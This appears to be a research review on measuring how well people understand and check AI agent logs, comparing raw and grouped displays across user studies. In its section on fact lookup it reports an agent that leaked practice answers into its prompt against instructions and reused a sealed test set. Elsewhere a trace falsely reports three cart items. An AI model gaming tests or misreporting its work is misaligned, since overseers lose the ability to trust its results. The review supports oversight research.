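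AgentGUI sorts the log by kind of entry, so it doesn't group actions by purpose either. Its activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results, and other views show files or terminal output. A reader could use it to list every command in Sam's run without seeing which ones belonged to "Email the invoice".

### When the display contains the answer

In both experiments, the people who built the display also wrote the questions. This can matter even if they acted honestly, because designers build a display to answer the questions they consider important and then naturally ask those questions in the test.

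The study by Jyu and colleagues is the clearest example of tasks that suit the viewer. One task was to find a command that was repeated many times, and the viewer merges repeated actions into a single node. Another was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, and the viewer draws larger arrowheads for longer thoughts. A short program could have answered either question without a display.

Felder and colleagues show how much a score can depend on whether the display gives the answer directly. They studied an AI model's written reasoning rather than its actions, but their display resembles an expandable log. A second model divided the reasoning into phases and gave each a label and a one-sentence summary, which readers could expand to see the original text. Eighteen people answered questions about three pieces of reasoning, one in plain text and one in each of two layouts of the new display.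 Asked what share of the reasoning went into checking the answer, they were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with either layout. The researchers point out that the new display showed this share directly.

Other questions required readers to find something the display didn't state. When Felder and colleagues asked at which step the model became confident of its answer, 11 of the 18 participants were right with plain text, 13 with one layout and 8 with the other. Both layouts had the same phases and summaries, so labels and grouping did not reliably help with this question. People wrote somewhat better accounts of the model's strategy with the new display (median grade 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (1.0). But they could draw on the display's summaries, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from their own understanding.

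*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared the full record of a failed coding run with a report that stated the root cause, and included a diagram and suggested repairs. Ten software developers identified the cause with an average accuracy of 42 percent from the record and 89 percent from the report. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 on a 7-point scale. Because the report gave the diagnosis, this shows that people can read and accept an explanation, which is useful when the explanation is right. The classifier behind the reports put 26 of 32 failures in the correct category, so a further experiment could test how readers respond to the reports on the other six.

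Tool designers who write their own test questions don't always get a favorable result. In the *AgentStepper* experiment, six people read one run in the new debugger and six read it in the ordinary console output and log files. The agent was supposed to add income tracking to a finance program but got stuck repeating the same edit. Some questions covered the whole run, such as whether the agent completed its task, and others asked how the last four changes were related or how the agent responded to the result of its first test. The median score was 67 percent with the debugger and 64 percent with the logs.

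This result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, since each group had six people and scores varied widely. But there are two good reasons to expect a smaller difference here than in the VibeTrace experiment. First, everyone with log files opened them in a code editor, which has text search and is a much stronger baseline than a terminal screen. Second, open-ended answers about how events were connected are harder to copy from a display than the location of an error.

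The study of approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues gives the best estimate of how much organization improves comprehension when the facts are identical. Comprehension was 57.1 percent with a short description of the proposed action, 76.7 percent with a full chronological log, and 81.7 percent with the same facts arranged around the action's consequence. About four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from having more information. The adjusted estimate for the arrangement is a gain of 5.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 14.8. This is much smaller than the 19 points in the VibeTrace experiment, and it would be reasonable to expect a benefit closer to 5 points from grouping alone.

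Researchers can reduce the bias by having someone who has seen only the raw log write the questions, or by collecting questions from users before building the display. *Atlas* partly does this. Its review tasks came from difficulties that researchers had described in interviews, and 14 other researchers then used both the new workspace and a standard one. The study recorded how well participants felt they understood the run, but not whether they were right. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with the new workspace and 3.8 with the standard one. *Atlas* says that such ratings don't establish better verification accuracy.

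### Looking up a fact and noticing a fault

A quiz question directs the reader's attention. If someone asks Sam which addresses the agent entered, he has a reason to open "Email the invoice" in an expandable log, and he gets full marks. His score shows that the information was easy to find once he had a reason to look, but not whether he would have looked without the question.

The AgentGUI quiz went further by telling people where to look. This was a sensible way to keep unfamiliarity with the software from distorting the comparison, but people overseeing an agent also have to work out where to look, and the quiz didn't test that. The runs offered a chance to test it. In one, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, then scored 100 percent on those questions and 42 percent on the real test. In another, it evaluated its image classifier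 twice on a test set that was supposed to stay sealed. The researchers could have asked, before any specific question, whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have. Their accuracy figures combine answers to prepared questions, so we can't tell from them how many people would have raised either problem unprompted.

Atlas provides some evidence that readers can miss facts that are in a log. The standard workspace contained every direction the agent had considered and rejected, but participants often had trouble finding these in the running text. When Atlas drew them as branches, participants noticed them and began to plan follow-up work. This supports the idea that structure can reveal things readers weren't looking for. But the diagram had a place for rejected directions because its designers expected people to want them. Designers would only add a branch for a fault such as "unexpected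 recipient" if they had already thought of it.

Quizzes are still relevant to real use. In *From Watching to Steering*, a separate group of eight expert users tended to look for answers to specific questions instead of reconstructing the whole run. A display that lets people answer such questions in half the time is worth having. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension scores rose and harmful approvals fell at each step from the plainest interface to the most elaborate. But most of that improvement came from extra information, so it doesn't show that making the same facts easier to look up would improve detection as much.

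A quiz designed to test intent labels would begin with an open question, such as "Did the agent do anything that Sam didn't ask for?", and then ask about particular actions, because asking about those first would reveal the answer to the open question. Some of the particular questions should be answerable from a label, and others only from inside a step. If labels helped with the first kind but made people less likely to find answers inside steps, an average score could easily show no difference.

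## Asking readers to predict the resulting system state

A reader can answer "Which addresses did the agent enter?" by copying two lines of the raw log. But to answer "What is in Sam's trash folder now?", the reader has to combine line 2, where the agent moves the duplicate invoice to the trash, with line 3, where the agent empties the trash.

This is state prediction, a task in which the reader says what the computer, files or accounts look like after the logged actions. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which sets such tasks for AI models, builds each one from an initial state, a series of small updates and a question about the final state. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the same idea as a formula when they turn agent logs into training questions for language models:

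```
s_t = U(s_{t−1}, e_t)
```

Here e_t is an action, s_t is the state after it, and U is the rule for how an action changes the state. The reader therefore needs to know the state before the run and what each action does, as well as the actions themselves. A mistake about an early action carries over into every later state that depends on it.

These extra demands also make scores harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't know the webmail shortcut for Bcc will misjudge what Dana can see on her copy of the email, however carefully they read the log. Testing each person on both formats removes much of this problem.

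### Freezing a flight simulator

In the late 1980s, the engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test how well pilots know what is going on around them. She describes it in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). The experimenter freezes a flight simulator at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot quick questions at three levels: perception of data such as the aircraft's speed, comprehension of what the data mean, and projection of what will happen in the near future.

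The simulator records the true values at the moment of the freeze. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for ground speed, and a blank counts as wrong. Endsley recommends drawing the questions at random from everything a pilot needs to know, because people shift their attention to whatever they expect the test to cover.

Critics worried that the freezes would change how pilots fly. Endsley had six former military pilots fly 90 simulated missions. The pilots knew there would be no freeze in a third of the missions, expected one that never came in another third, and expected one and got it in the rest. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (p = 0.86), and their own losses did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, but other studies also found that freezes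 did no harm. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 reviews covering more than 477 studies. They found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for most of the 37 other tools, along with some concerns about how practical it is.

In the invoice run, a perception question would be whether the agent emptied the trash, and a comprehension question would be whether Sam's old tax form still exists. A projection question might be what will happen when Sam tries to restore the form next week. Most state prediction therefore belongs to the middle level, comprehension, despite its name. Endsley cautions that people who only watch a recording may have a different awareness from people doing the task. That matters less for agent logs, because people who check a finished run in practice are also only reading a record of it.

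### Predicting what a program prints

Researchers who study code comprehension often show people a short program and ask what it will print. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, count 30 studies that used this task. They also collected 111 questions from earlier studies, and 17 of those questions concern a program's internal state, such as the final value of a variable.

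In a study of which tasks best measure understanding, five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods by difficulty, and 44 students then worked on the same methods. The time students took to predict the output matched the engineers' ranking most closely, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The students' own difficulty ratings had correlations of only 0.50 and 0.64. Accuracy on questions about syntax, such as whether a variable appears in a condition, had a correlation of −0.37, though with eight methods that could easily be chance. These results are a good reason to ask about effects rather than wording, and to time the answers as well as score them. They don't show that people who predict outputs well also notice faults.

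An older experiment comes closer to the question of grouping. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, had 162 people predict the exact output of ten short Python programs, and varied details of each program between participants. One program was, in outline:

```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line is indented, so it belongs to the loop and prints four times. With no blank lines, 15 percent of answers treated it as coming after the loop, compared with 59 percent when there were two blank lines. The blank lines don't change what Python does, but people read them as the end of a group.

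Function names also misled people. Another program passed a variable through functions called `add_1` and `twice`, which did their arithmetic but never returned the result, so the variable kept its starting value of 4. About half the participants got this wrong, usually answering 22, which would have been correct if the functions had done what their names implied. People made fewer mistakes about the order of operations when the researchers lined up similar calculations in columns.

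A misplaced blank line in code is like a step boundary in the wrong place in a log, and a function name is like an intent label. The researchers wrote some of these programs to violate expectations, and 94 of the 162 participants had a year or less of Python experience. Error rates would probably be lower for experienced users reading ordinary logs. But every participant had the complete code on the screen, so the result is relevant to expandable logs as well as to logs that show only labels.

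### Predicting what an AI model will do

Research on explanations of AI also uses a prediction task, called forward simulation, in which people see an input and predict the model's output. If they have learned how the model works from an explanation, their predictions should improve.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether participants could predict the output of classifiers that judged whether movie reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again, so the researchers could attribute any improvement to the explanations. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered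 version.

Across 2,166 responses, only two of 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement in accuracy, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings from participants but did not clearly improve their predictions.

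The classifiers are outdated and their scores are little guide to how well people understand today's agents, but the test design is still useful. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because an explanation can give away the answer. They also made sure half the model's outputs were wrong, so people couldn't succeed by assuming it was right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test for language models' explanations of their own behavior.

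In forward simulation, people predict what the model will do, whereas in state prediction they work out what is now true of the computer. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants saw the current board of a strategy game, with the number of bases, workers and soldiers on each side, and chose which plan an AI player would follow next. In a state prediction test, participants would instead read a log and predict the resulting state.

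A reader can be good at predicting an agent's next action but bad at predicting the resulting system state. Someone familiar with the agent may predict that it will finish by writing Sam a cheerful report, yet not know that the trash is empty. The next action matters to people who want to interrupt a running agent. After the run, Sam needs to know what state the system is in, so a study of finished runs should ask about that state and score any questions about the agent's habits separately.

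### Building the answer key

A researcher who adapts these methods to agent logs first needs a record of the true state. The simplest way to get one is to run the agent on a test machine and save the machine's files, mailboxes, permissions and settings before and after the run. For Sam's email, the researcher should also check the recipients' test mailboxes, because "OK" in line 12 means only that the click went through.

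If only the log survives, the researcher may be able to reconstruct part of the state. Peng and colleagues start from a complete copy of a file, replay every successful edit and, where possible, check the result against the agent's next full reading of the file. They end the log before that reading so nobody can copy the answer from it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) instead uses a language model to infer the state from an agent's tool calls. Using that inferred state as the answer key in a user study would be risky, because if the model missed the emptied trash, a reader's correct answer would be scored as wrong.

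That work also checks whether the final state is the one the user's goal required. A state-prediction study must instead score answers against the state that actually resulted. Sam wanted one recipient and got two, so an answer key based on what he wanted would mark readers correct if they missed the second.

The system state also includes whether Sam can get something back, which needs its own check. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions by how reversible they are, warns that having an undo command doesn't prove that it restores what was there before. Its tests found an exception involving unfinished merges in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The researcher should try the recovery on a copy of the machine before writing "recoverable" in the answer key.

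### Freezing the log and scoring the answers

The researcher freezes a log by cutting it off at some point and asking about the state there. Sam can still restore the duplicate invoice after line 2, but not after line 3. After line 11, the invoice is attached to an email that the agent hasn't sent. A grouped log can't be frozen there fairly, because the label "Email the invoice" would suggest that the email has been sent. Researchers comparing formats should therefore freeze the log only at the end of a step, which in this run is after line 3, 5 or 12.

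Endsley hides the displays during questions, but Arvan and colleagues left the code visible to avoid testing memory. Sam can keep the log open while he checks his computer, so leaving it visible during the questions is closer to real use.

The questions should cover more than the files named in the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists changes that agents may make without the user intending them, including deleted or new files, reorganized folders, and altered accounts, system settings or network settings. Some questions should be about things the agent did not change, such as whether Sam's mail now forwards to anyone. Otherwise a participant could do well by assuming everything changed.

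Suppose two people answer six questions about the finished invoice run. Both know from the question sheet that the folder held 14 files at the start and that the trash contained an old tax form. One has the raw log and the other has only the three labels. Their answers are invented:

| Question | Recorded state | Raw-log reader | Grouped-log reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the 2025 invoices? | In a 2025 folder | In a 2025 folder | In a 2025 folder |
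| Where is March's invoice? | Still in the main folder | Still in the main folder | In a 2026 folder |
| How many of the files are left? | 13 | 13 | Can't tell |
| What is in the trash? | Nothing | Nothing | The duplicate and the tax form |
| Who received the email? | Dana and quickledger | Dana and quickledger | Dana |
| Which recipients can Dana see? | Only herself | Herself and quickledger | Only herself |

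The raw-log reader gets five right and one wrong. The grouped-log reader gets two right and three wrong, and answers "can't tell" once. Endsley would count "can't tell" as wrong, but reporting it separately is better here because a reader who knows that the labels don't give the number of files may check, while one who is sure the tax form is in the trash has no reason to.

The mistake about March's invoice is like the mistakes about `add_1` and `twice`. "Sort invoices by year" suggests a folder for every year, but the agent made only one. In the last row, the grouped-log reader is right by accident, without knowing about the hidden recipient. The raw-log reader knows more about the email but loses the point because they mistook the second address for an ordinary copy. The researcher should give credit for that row only if the reader also correctly identifies who received the email.

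### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared raw and grouped logs by asking people to predict the resulting state. AgentTrace comes close, with an experiment that used planted harmful actions and included a clean-up task and questions about lasting changes. The quiz in *From Watching to Steering* had no questions about the final state.

*AgentGUI* asked users which files a run produced, but its interface has a view of the files, so they could look up the answer instead of working it out from the actions. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a study with 35 participants, the experimenter requests an undo after an action has taken effect. The interface has to show what is still reversible, so the same problem would arise. Such displays may help Sam more than any log, but a test that includes them can't measure how well people reason from a log.

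Results from AI models can't fill the gap either. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave a small model a series of events that showed which file's lock had switched but not the lock's new position. When the model answered without reasoning first, it tended to give the old position. People might make the same mistake, and such switches would be good test material, but nobody can infer people's error rate from the model's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used in place of human readers can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test. If a model worked out the state from the commands alone, its answers would not show whether the labels help people.

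Hansen and colleagues' study of programmers is the best remaining guide. Its results suggest that grouping helps people predict the state when the steps match what the agent did, and hurts when a label overstates what the agent did or a boundary is in the wrong place. Opening the steps may not correct the error, since the programmers could see every line of code and about half still got the variable wrong.

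## Judging whether an agent's finished work is correct

Researchers can test how well people judge an agent's finished work by showing them a task, the agent's result and some version of the log, and asking whether the result is correct. The fullest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran three studies using Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. Participants missed many of the agent's errors. An interface designed to expose those errors made participants more confident in their judgments but didn't help them catch more errors.

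### Errors the agent made by itself

The three studies used natural errors, which are mistakes an agent makes by itself in a real run. Magentic-UI made many of them, correctly answering only 27.6 percent of the questions in AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web searches (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took most of their tasks from the same benchmark. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a researcher today would have to collect more runs or set harder tasks to find as many errors.

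Natural errors are hard to imitate realistically. When an agent misreads a price, it uses the wrong price in its calculations and final summary, so the rest of the trace is consistent with the mistake. A researcher who plants an error by editing one line has to rewrite everything that follows, or leave a contradiction that reveals the error.

But some important faults rarely occur naturally. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that judges whether web agents succeeded and classifies their failures. In runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 on three benchmarks, the system counted 40 to 50 hallucinations (claims that the screenshots contradict or don't support) per 100 runs, but only 0.2 to 2 unrequested side effects. The blind copy in Sam's run is an unrequested side effect, so a researcher might have to search through 50 to 500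 runs to find a natural example.

People also disagree about whether a run succeeded. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators judged 106 web runs and disagreed about 22 (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When the annotators saw the AI system's reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to the system. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports somewhat better agreement. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents, and pairs of them agreed 88.4 percent of the time on average. They settled their disagreements by discussion. If a single researcher writes the answer key for a user study, a participant who spots a failure the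 researcher missed will be marked wrong.

Questions with one checkable answer reduce this problem, but unstated assumptions can still affect the answer. When Magentic-UI looked up prices at the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State. At the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. Either assumption could be wrong for a particular family. *HANSEL* stated in its version of the museum question that the family lives in Washington, so the agent did not have to assume it.

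### A pizza, tuna appetizers and an aquarium

Magentic-UI's trace is an expandable log whose steps come from the agent's plan, which the user can edit. Each step has a title, such as "Find the latest arXiv papers on computer-use", and collapses into a summary when the agent finishes it. Unusually, the agent writes these intent labels before it acts, so they describe what it meant to do. Each label also covers a large part of the task, since Mozannar and colleagues found that the typical plan on three benchmarks had only two steps.

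In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They asked it to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart, to save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site in a file, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could change the plan, interrupt the agent or take over its browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

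The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. This person would have passed a comprehension question about the trace while still being wrong about what was in the cart. Grouping had little to do with the mistake, because the false statement would have been just as convincing in a longer list.

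The aquarium error was harder to see. The question was about two adults and two children, aged five and two, visiting four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. The calculation multiplies the price by four visits, so a guess that is $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high. The label "Calculate the savings" would accurately describe the step whether the agent had looked up the price or guessed it.

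Three of the six people affected noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, but one wanted the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't Washington residents, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

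These figures therefore can't be converted into hit rates. A wrong final result might mean that the person missed the error, noticed it but failed to get it fixed, or decided it didn't matter. One participant who got five of the six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but chose to trust it anyway.

Several participants in the study checked the trace only if something in the final answer looked wrong. That strategy can catch an absurd total, but it misses a believable one based on an estimated youth price. The interface didn't seem to bother people much, even though 16 of the 31 completed attempts had ended in a wrong result. Mozannar and colleagues, who appear to be describing the same sessions, report an average score of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and three quarters of participants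 agreed that the system was easy to use.

### A flowchart, cited text and a checklist

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three ways to summarize it. They made the summaries by hand for runs that had already finished:

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions in order, with a box around actions that it repeated.
- The cited text is a short paragraph that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open screenshots.
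- The checklist gives the requirements that a correct answer must meet, each marked as met or not, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

Of the three, the flowchart is closest to a grouped log because it organizes the run by what the agent did, while the checklist organizes it by what the user asked for. Participants could also open the full Magentic-UI trace in every case.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three outputs with each summary. Two of the three outputs were wrong. The percentages that the researchers report imply these counts:

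| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right outputs judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on wrong outputs | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Visits to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

When people accepted a wrong output, they often said it was because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote that the overall process looked "quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. Five people gave the same reason for accepting correct outputs.

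A sensible process is weak evidence that a run is right, because most wrong runs have one too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all runs are right, and that 95 percent of right runs and 80 percent of wrong runs follow a process that looks reasonable. Learning that a run looks reasonable would then raise the chance that it is right from 50 percent to only 54 percent. In the aquarium task, the agent looked up the prices, multiplied them by four and compared the total with the cost of the passes, as nearly anyone would, but one of the prices was wrong.

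The process did help people when the agent had skipped a whole step. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with kids had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. With a grouped log, people might therefore spot a skipped step much more easily than a badly done one.

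A plausible process can also mislead experienced annotators. One annotator for Rosset and colleagues described an agent's search for a weekly house cleaner. The agent had applied a weekly filter on one website, so the annotator felt it had met the requirement. But the agent then recommended a cleaner from a different source, where nothing confirmed that the cleaner came weekly. The annotator became "more cautious about rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

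The ranking of the three summaries is much less certain than the explanation people gave for their mistakes. Each summary came with its own tasks, so each percentage for wrong outputs depends on only two runs. One wrong output shown with the checklist looks easier to reject, whatever the display, than one shown with the flowchart. The first was a list of five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, only two of which qualified, so a participant could reject it by finding one gym that didn't belong. The second was a link to an outdated or otherwise wrong version of the dog genome, and rejecting it meant working out which files had been current in May 2020.

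The scoring also differed between tasks. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong outputs shown with the cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. This may have made the cited text look better than it was.

The checklist's lead may also be due to time. People spent almost two minutes longer on wrong outputs with the checklist than with the flowchart, and they consulted the full trace twice as often. Some consulted it because they found the checklist confusing without an account of what happened in the run. If people catch more errors with a summary because it leads them to check the actions, that is useful in an expandable log, but the summary alone might not have worked.

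Participants seemed to sense this. On average they ranked the full trace last of the four displays for overall preference, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well each would help with checking put it first.

### The controlled comparison

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon beside a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot, with the key passage highlighted. The standard version closely reproduced the Magentic-UI trace, including all the agent's text and screenshots.

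Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged four outputs in each version. All eight outputs came from real GPT-5 runs, and half were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the order of the versions and which tasks appeared in each. Participants said whether each output was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely.

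All four errors were wrong answers to questions. In one, the agent named the wrong investment fund. In another, it calculated a group's savings from museum passes as $195 instead of $265. In the other two, the agent failed to find something. It reported that no film met the user's criteria when one did, and it named one member of Apple's board when the full answer had three. A list of the agent's actions has no entry for the film it didn't find, so the reader has to suspect that something is missing and search for it.

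Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the standard trace and 77.1 percent with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this difference as a Hedges' g of 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

The published results give the average confidence for each kind of verdict but not the number of verdicts. Those numbers can be worked out because confidence ratings are whole numbers and each version had 24 judgements of wrong outputs. With the standard trace, average confidence was 3.54 when people rejected a wrong output and 3.64 when they accepted one. Only a split of 13 rejections (46/13 ≈ 3.54) and 11 acceptances (40/11 ≈ 3.64) gives those averages. The same method gives 13 and 11 for the new interface, and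 the numbers for right outputs then follow from the overall accuracy.

This table is a reconstruction, with the published confidence averages in brackets:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output rejected | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
| Wrong output accepted | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Right output accepted | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Right output rejected | 2 (1.50) | 0 |

The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from two fewer rejections of correct outputs, and the people who made those two rejections had little confidence in them. Their two whole-number confidence ratings averaged 1.5, with a published standard deviation of 0.71, so the ratings must be 1 ("not at all confident") and 2 ("slightly confident").

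The study offers no sign that the new interface improves error detection, since people caught 13 of the 24 errors with each version. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, though. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better, and it would be wider after allowing for each person making several judgements. The hit rate was also low for people who had five minutes, a web browser and a researcher nearby. Of the 35 outputs people accepted with the new interface, 11 were wrong.

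The interface may have helped people reject wrong outputs faster. Those who correctly rejected one took an average of 230 seconds with the interface and 271 seconds with the standard trace (g = −0.65), though the interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, just includes zero. People took about three and a half minutes to accept right outputs with either version, so any time saved was probably in finding errors that readers would have found anyway.

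### When confidence stops being a warning

The clearest change was in people's confidence when they missed an error, which rose on average from 3.64 (between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident) to 4.82 (nearly "quite confident"). This is a large effect (g = 0.85), but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be close to zero. The calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

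Among the outputs people accepted, which are the ones they would go on to use, average confidence with the standard trace was 5.05 for right outputs and 3.64 for wrong ones. Rechecking the acceptances they felt least sure about would have given people a fair chance of finding the mistakes. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right outputs and 4.82 for wrong ones, so the same recheck would have been little better than picking at random.

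The gap in confidence between right and wrong acceptances fell from 1.4 points to about −0.1, because people became surer of the wrong outputs they accepted and a little less sure of the right ones. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, again treating every judgement as independent, gives this 1.5-point change a standard error of about 0.7. The result is suggestive and worth testing in a larger study, but a dozen people are too few to establish it.

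The green checks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account of its work. One participant said the check mark made the system seem completely confident. Verifying each requirement independently might have helped participants catch more errors and better judge how confident to be, but generating the marks automatically could introduce new errors.

### What a free browser does to the comparison

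Many participants in the controlled study did the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have made the results of the two versions more similar. If someone looks up the museum's prices and redoes the sum, their verdict depends very little on the display.

In HANSEL, 14 participants checked web agents' answers, half of which were wrong. They used either a standard interface with source links or a new one that reopened the important web pages as the agent had left them. Both included a step-by-step record of the run. With the standard interface, people gave 42 correct answers but reached only 2 of them without leaving the interface. Some used the record as instructions and repeated the agent's searches and filters one by one. With the new interface, people reached 23 of 46 correct answers without leaving it.

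The results resemble those of the controlled study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 17 of 28 cases (60.7 percent) with the standard interface and 19 of 28 (67.9 percent) with the new one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.29), but average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 (p < 0.001). That average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether people became surer of their mistakes. But *HANSEL* describes participants who mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

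Several participants in the controlled study said they wanted an easier way to check, because they wouldn't put this much effort into everyday tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Hit rates in ordinary use could therefore be lower than 13 in 24, and the display might matter more because people would have little other information to judge by.

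People also can't check many of the tasks they give to agents by redoing the work. Sam can search for museum prices a second time, but he can't find out who received his email by sending it again. None of the wrong outputs in the controlled study involved a deleted file, a message or a purchase. The participants were all technology employees who had used agents before, and people with less experience might do worse or be more suspicious.

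None of the three studies had people use a raw log alone, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on grouping. The standard trace already had the plan's steps and summaries, and the new interface kept them and added a checklist. The controlled study therefore measures the effect of adding guidance to an expandable log. Showing people the same eight runs as a plain list of actions, with the same screenshots and no browser, would show whether the steps and summaries helped them catch those 13 errors or made the other 11 harder to notice.

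## Experiments in which developers diagnose failed runs

Participants in a diagnosis study know that the run failed and have to find where and why. In one way this is easier than judging finished work. If Sam looks for an old tax form and finds his trash folder empty, he has a reason to open "Remove duplicate invoices" and a good idea of what to look for inside. He has no such reason to look for the blind copy. A display could therefore help people explain failures they already know about without helping them notice others.

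Diagnosis is harder because the reader has to explain the failure. Wang and colleagues point out in their review of agent logs that a bad outcome doesn't show which part of the run introduced the error or how it spread. For example, when Magentic-UI guessed the aquarium's youth price, the error began with the guess, but the user saw it as a wrong total. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds the question of when the failure became inevitable, which may be at yet another step.

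### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Scoring a diagnosis requires an answer key, which experts must make. For *AgentRx* (2026), Barke, Goyal and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs by hand, marking the critical failure step in each. According to *DoVer* (2025), the usual target is the earliest single step responsible for the failure, but an agent may make several attempts at a task within one run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found runs with more than one plausible failure point. A key that accepts only one would count some sensible readers' answers as wrong.

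*AgentStepper* avoided this problem by using runs that failed because of a known bug in the program around the model. In one run, the agent was trying to repair a Java library, and a tool reported success although it hadn't applied the agent's change to the code. Participants had 12 minutes per run to find the bug. People reading log files found it in 2 of 12 attempts, and people using the debugger in 6 of 10. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07 even if every attempt counts as independent.

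The same two groups had scored almost equally on factual questions about another run. The debugger may have helped more here because it showed the file changes after every tool call, so a reader could see a success message next to unchanged code. That comparison is very hard to make from the log files alone. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from extra information, though participants also had a one-sentence summary of each event.

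In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Bansal and colleagues gave six people two failed runs along with the expected answers. Participants used a full debugger for one run and a version without the overview diagram or the ability to rewind the agents for the other. They described the errors equally well with both. With the full debugger, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried a first edit, which suggests how much time a good grouped log might save.

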